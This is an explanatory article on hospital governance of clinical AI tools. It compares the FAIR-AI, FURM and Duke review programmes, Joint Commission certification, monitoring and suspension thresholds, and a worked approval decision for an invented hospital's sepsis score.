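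The process has some weak points. The leader who requested the tool helps rate its risk, and in discussion with the data scientist can change a screening answer and return the tool to the low-risk group. A second reviewer with no stake in the request would be an easy safeguard. FAIR-AI also allows reviewers to skip local validation if the developer's data closely resemble the hospital's, and gives radiology imaging as an example. This exception looks too generous, because a change in file format made the infant kidney model in Toronto fail on images from the same hospital.

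Committees also exempt some products from review. FAIR-AI does not cover physical devices that contain AI. UW Health's committee, described in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, does not necessarily review AI in an FDA-approved device if the hospital cannot modify the model and its performance is well established. Skipping these reviews saves work, but a hospital that cannot change a model can still choose whether to use it and how staff respond to it.

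### Who decides and who is accountable

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance of September 2025 suggests that AI governance involve executives, clinicians, and specialists in IT, cybersecurity, privacy, safety reporting and regulatory or ethical compliance, along with people who represent affected staff and patients. Hospitals need not form a new committee for this. At least one designated person should have technical expertise, ideally in AI, and the hospital's board should receive regular updates.

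The co-chairs of Duke Health's committee are the medical school's vice dean for data science and the chief quality officer of the health system's technology department, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*. The committee also includes the chairs of subcommittees on regulation, evaluation and implementation. A hospital could add someone from its ethics committee, who could recognise when a proposed "evaluation" is really research that needs approval.

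Patients can advise on particular tools as well as on AI in general. Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes a standing panel of patients who receive training before doing so. The ethics team asks them, for example, how a tool should balance missed cases against false alarms. At the invented hospital, the question would be whether to use the developer's threshold or the higher one, which would halve the false alerts but miss another 120 ill patients a year.

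A majority vote is a poor way to settle some objections. The invented hospital could give three members a veto, each on a single ground:

- the lawyer, if the use would be unlawful;
- the clinical safety lead, if the risk to patients is unacceptable;
- the head of emergency nursing, if there are too few staff to answer the alerts.

Each veto would need written reasons. The person requesting the tool should answer questions but not vote, and the developer should leave before the discussion.

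The hospital should also name one executive who is accountable for the decision, such as the medical director. Stanford Health Care assigns three "owners" to a tool, one for the clinical service, one for the budget and one for computing. That makes sense for daily work, but each owner could leave a fault, such as a late blood result, to the others unless one person is responsible for the whole tool.

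### FAIR-AI, FURM and Duke's programme

Stanford requires a "FURM" assessment, short for fair, useful and reliable models, for every AI system staff propose to deploy. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) divides the assessment into three stages. The first covers why the hospital needs the tool, how useful it would be, what it would cost and what ethical problems it raises. The second plans the technical work, training and rollout. The third plans a silent trial, a live trial and monitoring.

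A computer simulation estimates usefulness by combining the model's accuracy with the number of staff available to act on its output. For the invented hospital, such a simulation could show before purchase that a department able to assess eight flagged patients a day cannot keep up with nearly 13 alerts.

Duke's Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight programme follows each tool through a series of checkpoints. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes four phases, beginning with model development and silent evaluation. Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists evidence that teams may have to submit before clinical use, including a training plan, screenshots of the interface and a fact sheet that users can open. The committee may also require an approved IRB protocol.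 For a later checkpoint, Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) calls for a monitoring report and a check of the tool on a small, representative group of patients, for instance by reviewing their records.

| | FAIR-AI | FURM | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main steps | Screen, in-depth review, committee if high risk | Why, how and impact | Checkpoints from development or purchase to monitoring |
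| Who decides | Data scientist and clinical leader; committee for high-risk tools | Executive committee, which meets monthly | Oversight committee with three subcommittees |
| Time | Short for low-risk tools | One stage of one assessment a month | Reviews continue throughout use |
| Cost | "Significant" time and resources | Staff time from data science, finance, IT and ethics | Staff time for the committee and subcommittees |
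| Reported volume | About half of tools rated low risk | Six tools assessed, two advanced | 52 algorithms in 2022 |

Stanford's reviews are thorough but slow. At one stage a month, the team can take four tools a year through all three stages. Its goal was to bring three to five projects a year into use. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* counted 52 algorithms, which would take 13 years to review at four a year. A hospital with many requests therefore needs something like FAIR-AI's screen, even if it uses Stanford's methods for the riskiest tools.

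The ethics part of a FURM assessment alone involves interviewing eight to ten people and has a 30-day target. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate one model into clinical work. If a review took 200 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, it would cost $20,000, about a tenth of the integration cost. Reviews would then pay for themselves by stopping one poor project in every ten reviewed.

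Stanford's committee based its early decisions more on how many patients a tool would affect and how much it would cost than on its accuracy. The committee advanced a tool that screens for narrowed leg arteries, which would affect about 1,400 patients a year, and one that improves documentation and billing codes, which would affect about 35,000. It did not advance a tool for spotting heart attacks in the emergency department, because it would affect only about 150 patients a year at a high cost per patient. It also did not advance a tool to prevent emergency visits by cancer patients, which needed full-time nurses for too few people.

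These are reasonable uses of a limited budget, but they favour common conditions. A tool that saves lives among 150 patients may be worth more than one that improves billing for 35,000, and Stanford does not require every project to pay for itself. A committee that refuses a tool should record whether the reason was safety or cost, so that another hospital does not confuse the two.

There is little evidence on which process protects patients best. Shah and colleagues, who promote their own system for testing an AI agent, point out that both FAIR-AI and *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of 35 governance frameworks, lack operational data from governing deployed tools. The review looked for frameworks that cover the whole of implementation, so it is a good source of checklists but doesn't prove that they work.

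### What the Joint Commission's certification covers

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) want hospitals to check a tool for bias before deployment and to keep checking afterwards. They also want hospitals to find out whether the developer's training data represented the right patients, and whether the tool has been "tuned and/or tested on local data". A hospital can do this local tuning or testing itself or with the developer.

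The guidance is much less demanding than the invented hospital's pass marks. It sets no minimum number of patients, minimum sensitivity or maximum gap between groups, and it qualifies some of its advice with "when possible". The wording "tuned and/or tested" could cover a tool that somebody adjusted to local data without retesting it.

CHAI published playbooks in mid-2026 to turn the guidance into working procedures. More than 100 healthcare organisations helped develop them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The playbooks cover eight subjects, including policy, staffing, risk assessment, suppliers and training.

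Days later, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification that examines a hospital's governance, data management, work on bias, monitoring and training. Organisations can apply without Joint Commission accreditation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

The certificate does not cover individual tools. It also does not cover whether a particular use is appropriate, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026). A certified hospital could follow its procedures and still approve a sepsis score that misses two-thirds of cases. The certificate gives a patient or an inspector reason to expect that a decision record exists, and the next step is to ask for it.

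### Conditions to write before launch

A committee should write its conditions before anyone becomes attached to the tool. If it waits until results disappoint, the tool's supporters will help decide what level of performance is unacceptable.

**Permitted use.** Wells and colleagues warn that staff may use a tool for unapproved purposes once it is easy to access. Ward doctors at the invented hospital might start checking the emergency score for patients already admitted, although nobody has tested it on them. The approval should therefore specify which patients the score is for, when it may be used, by whom and for what action, and the software should hide it in all other cases.

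For monitoring, FAIR-AI requires the clinical leader to confirm regularly that the tool is still in its approved use, that data and working routines have not changed much, that the benefits are appearing, and that there are no new risks or regulatory concerns. Without numbers, this confirmation is weak evidence, because a leader who never sees the missed cases can sincerely report no problems. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for sepsis tools has a space for how often to check a measure. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend more frequent checks for tools that are closer to decisions about patients.

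When monthly patient numbers are small, it is easy to set a bad trigger for suspending a tool. The invented hospital sees about 67 ill patients a month, and a tool with a true sensitivity of 85% misses ten of them on average. If the hospital suspended the tool whenever monthly sensitivity fell below 80%, chance alone would trigger a suspension about one month in eight, and staff would soon stop taking the rule seriously.

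Two thresholds work better than one. Sixteen or more missed cases in a month should start an investigation, since that would happen by chance only about once in 27 months. Twenty-one or more should stop the tool, since that would happen by chance only about once in 1,750 months. If sensitivity fell to 60%, the second threshold would catch it in a given month about 94% of the time. It would catch a fall to 70% a little less than half the time, but the first threshold would usually catch it.

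*AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing AI that changes over time, also uses graduated responses. It uses both minimum safety values and a fixed reference level. In a test on sepsis data, a decline from the reference led to a clinical review instead of rejection. The fixed reference matters because a hospital that compares each version only with the previous one might accept a fall from 85% to 83%, then to 81%, then to 79%.

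Missed cases are a slow signal. The hospital waits 30 days for patients who go home and come back, so a tool that fails on 1 January might not breach the monthly limit until March. The committee needs faster measures as well:

| Measure | Expected | Investigate | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits without a score, each day | 1 of 110 | 5 or more | More than 10 |
| Alerts | 88 a week | Fewer than 60 or more than 116 a week | None for a whole day |
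| Ill patients missed, each month | 10 of 67 | 16 or more | 21 or more |
| Correct alerts that staff dismiss, each month | 7 of 57 | 14 or more | Retrain staff first |
| Harm to patients | None | Any near miss | A death or serious injury to which the tool may have contributed |

**Updates.** The hospital should run any new version on its stored test records before the version goes live. Duke asks teams to document changes to a tool's inputs, its interface, its recommended threshold or the decisions it supports. The interface belongs on that list because the radiologists who tested GPT-4's advice followed wrong diagnoses far more often in one format than in another. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to agree with suppliers on how the suppliers will report changes that may call for an unplanned check.

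A named person on every shift should be able to turn the tool off without asking permission. Staff must also be able to see when it is off. Otherwise they may read the absence of an alert as reassurance, which would make the department less safe than it was before it had the tool. The hospital should practise a shutdown before launch.

**Incident reports.** The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to treat harm or near misses involving AI like any other patient safety event. Staff report them internally, and the hospital tells the supplier and, for a regulated device, uses the FDA's reporting routes. The hospital can also send details without names to an independent body such as a Patient Safety Organization, which can spot the same fault at several hospitals. Staff will rarely report a missing alert because they do not know there should have been one, so those reports have to come from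 the monthly review of missed cases.

### Loosening oversight in stages

A hospital or regulator can reduce human checks step by step as results come in. Suppose a regulator lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit.

The AI can choose only from a short list of creams. That restriction limits the damage from a wrong choice, whatever the error rate. The doctor's role then shrinks as the number of patients grows:

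| Patients | What the doctor does | Highest error rate still compatible with no errors so far |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | No evidence yet |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | About 3% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | About 0.6% |

The last column applies the rule of three. If the true error rate were 3%, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before a doctor reviewed it. That may be acceptable for a tool that prescribes acne cream, which a patient can stop using while the doctor corrects the mistake, but not for one that sends people with chest pain home.

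The invented hospital can borrow the idea of stages but not the patient numbers, because it sees 100 patients in less than a day and only about two of them have the illness. In 500 visits it would see only ten ill patients, and a tool that found all ten could still have a true miss rate of 26%. The hospital should therefore measure each stage by the number of ill patients rather than visits. It should also require good results before each step and move the tool back a stage if the tool breaches a trigger.

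### How tools get round the review

Some tools reach the committee only after staff have started using them. A late review is better than none, and Stanford has a route for assessing systems that predate its programme. But once clinicians act on a tool's alerts, its accuracy is harder to measure, and the committee is under pressure to justify stopping the tool rather than approving it. If a tool should have been reviewed earlier, the safest course is usually to hide its output and run it silently until the review ends, unless its sudden removal would endanger patients.

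Other tools arrive in software updates, such as when a health record supplier adds a risk score in a routine release. Nobody fills in an intake form because the hospital hasn't made a new purchase. The hospital can require by contract that new AI features arrive switched off, and compare each release with its inventory of approved tools. healthsystemCIO's *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025) describes another safeguard, a single intake for all technology decisions with extra oversight when AI is involved. This can catch AI inside a product that the requester considers ordinary software.

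Clinicians can also use tools that their hospital never bought. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (6 November 2026) reports that Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming, restricted access to OpenEvidence, a service that answers doctors' questions from medical literature. It had found that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. Monument's chief information officer then faced objections to the restriction.

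Those objections are understandable. According to the same report, 952,008 American clinicians sent OpenEvidence 271 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026, about 285 each. Physicians asked more often about treatment than about diagnosis. The research did not establish whether the answers were right or helped patients, so the tool's popularity cannot replace a review. But that popularity suggests that a ban without an alternative will push some clinicians to use it on their own phones, where the hospital can monitor even less.

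A better response is to review popular tools quickly, offer an approved version with a suitable data agreement, and state in one sentence what staff must never enter. Other hospitals have connected such tools to their health records. This can give them more control over patient data, but it also makes the tool part of routine care, so they need to test it first.

### Small hospitals and shared reviews

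A small hospital may have no data scientist to run even the ten-question screen. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest using existing quality and safety teams and getting help with monitoring from suppliers. Existing teams are a sensible place to start. Suppliers can provide monitoring software, but a supplier that also decides whether its own tool is failing has a conflict of interest.

Wells and colleagues expect smaller health systems to need regional partnerships for high-risk tools. They also warn that relying on another organisation's evaluation, though faster, can bring in its biases and conflicts. Callahan and colleagues offered Stanford's help to a proposed national network of laboratories that would test health AI for many hospitals.

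Hospitals can save work by sharing reviews, as they can by sharing validation. If 20 small hospitals each wanted the same 12 tools, a shared service could do 12 full reviews instead of 240, leaving each hospital with 12 short local reviews.

Hospitals can use a shared service to test accuracy, check the developer's evidence, draft contract terms and answer the ethical questions. The service should publish its evidence, its refusals and the conditions it recommends, and hospitals rather than developers should pay for it. Each hospital should make the approval decision itself, because a shared service cannot know whether a nurse there is free at 3 a.m. to answer an alert, or who on that shift can turn the tool off. A small hospital that cannot complete its local review should use only low-risk tools until it can.

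### A decision for the invented hospital

The invented hospital's committee first met after the silent trial, in which the tool flagged 149 of 196 ill patients in time. That was too uncertain a result to pass, so the committee postponed its decision. Suppose the hospital then repaired the data feed and repeated the trial, and this time the tool flagged 168 of 196 in time. The small live trial followed, and staff judged the alerts well. The committee's decision could fit on one page:

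| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Outcome | **Approve for restricted use.** The approval expires after 18 months |
| Permitted use | Adults in the emergency department, once, when the first blood results arrive. The tool may raise a patient's priority but never lower it |
| Accuracy on old records | 680 of 800 ill patients found (85%; 95% confidence interval 83% to 87%), with nearly 13 alerts a day |
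| Accuracy on live data | 168 of 196 flagged in time (86%; 81% to 91%). Pass |
| Bias audit | Sensitivity of 80% for patients who need an interpreter and 86% for others. Inconclusive |
| Use by staff | Staff dismissed 10 of 78 correct alerts in six weeks. Acceptable |
| Benefit to patients | Unknown |
| Condition on language | Staff call an interpreter on arrival, and a nurse reassesses each unflagged patient who needs one. This affects about ten patients a day and takes about 100 minutes |
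| Condition on benefit | The hospital seeks ethics approval for a trial randomised by day. Without evidence that ill patients receive treatment sooner, the committee will not renew |
| First stage | For the next 200 ill patients, about 13 weeks, a senior clinician reviews every missed case and every dismissed alert each week |
| Second stage | If no suspension trigger has been breached, the reviews become monthly and cover all missed cases and a sample of alerts |
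| Updates | No new version goes live before it passes on the stored records |
| Off switch | The senior nurse on each shift |
| Accountable person | The medical director, who reports to the board every three months |

The 18 months cover the first stage, then nearly 11 months of the randomised trial and a little time for analysis. The hospital has to meet the interpreter condition because it is approving the tool before the audit has produced a result. If it cannot spare the 100 minutes, it should wait for data from partner hospitals.

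The committee should also record what would have led it to refuse. It would have done so on any of these grounds:

- The tool needed a regulator's authorisation for this use and did not have it.
- The developer would not share its test results or allow a local test.
- The whole confidence interval for sensitivity was below 80%.
- Staff recognised clearly fewer of the missed patients when they could see the tool's output.
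- The department could not answer the alerts at any threshold worth using.
- The developer insisted on changing the model without notice.

In Duke University's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs the university's programme, gives a broader rule. If the answers about a tool are unclear, or if it creates more risk than benefit, "we do not move forward." The invented hospital's committee is less strict, because it is going ahead without knowing whether patients benefit. It can justify this only because nurses still assess everyone, the tool cannot lower anyone's priority, and the approval ends unless the trial finds a benefit.
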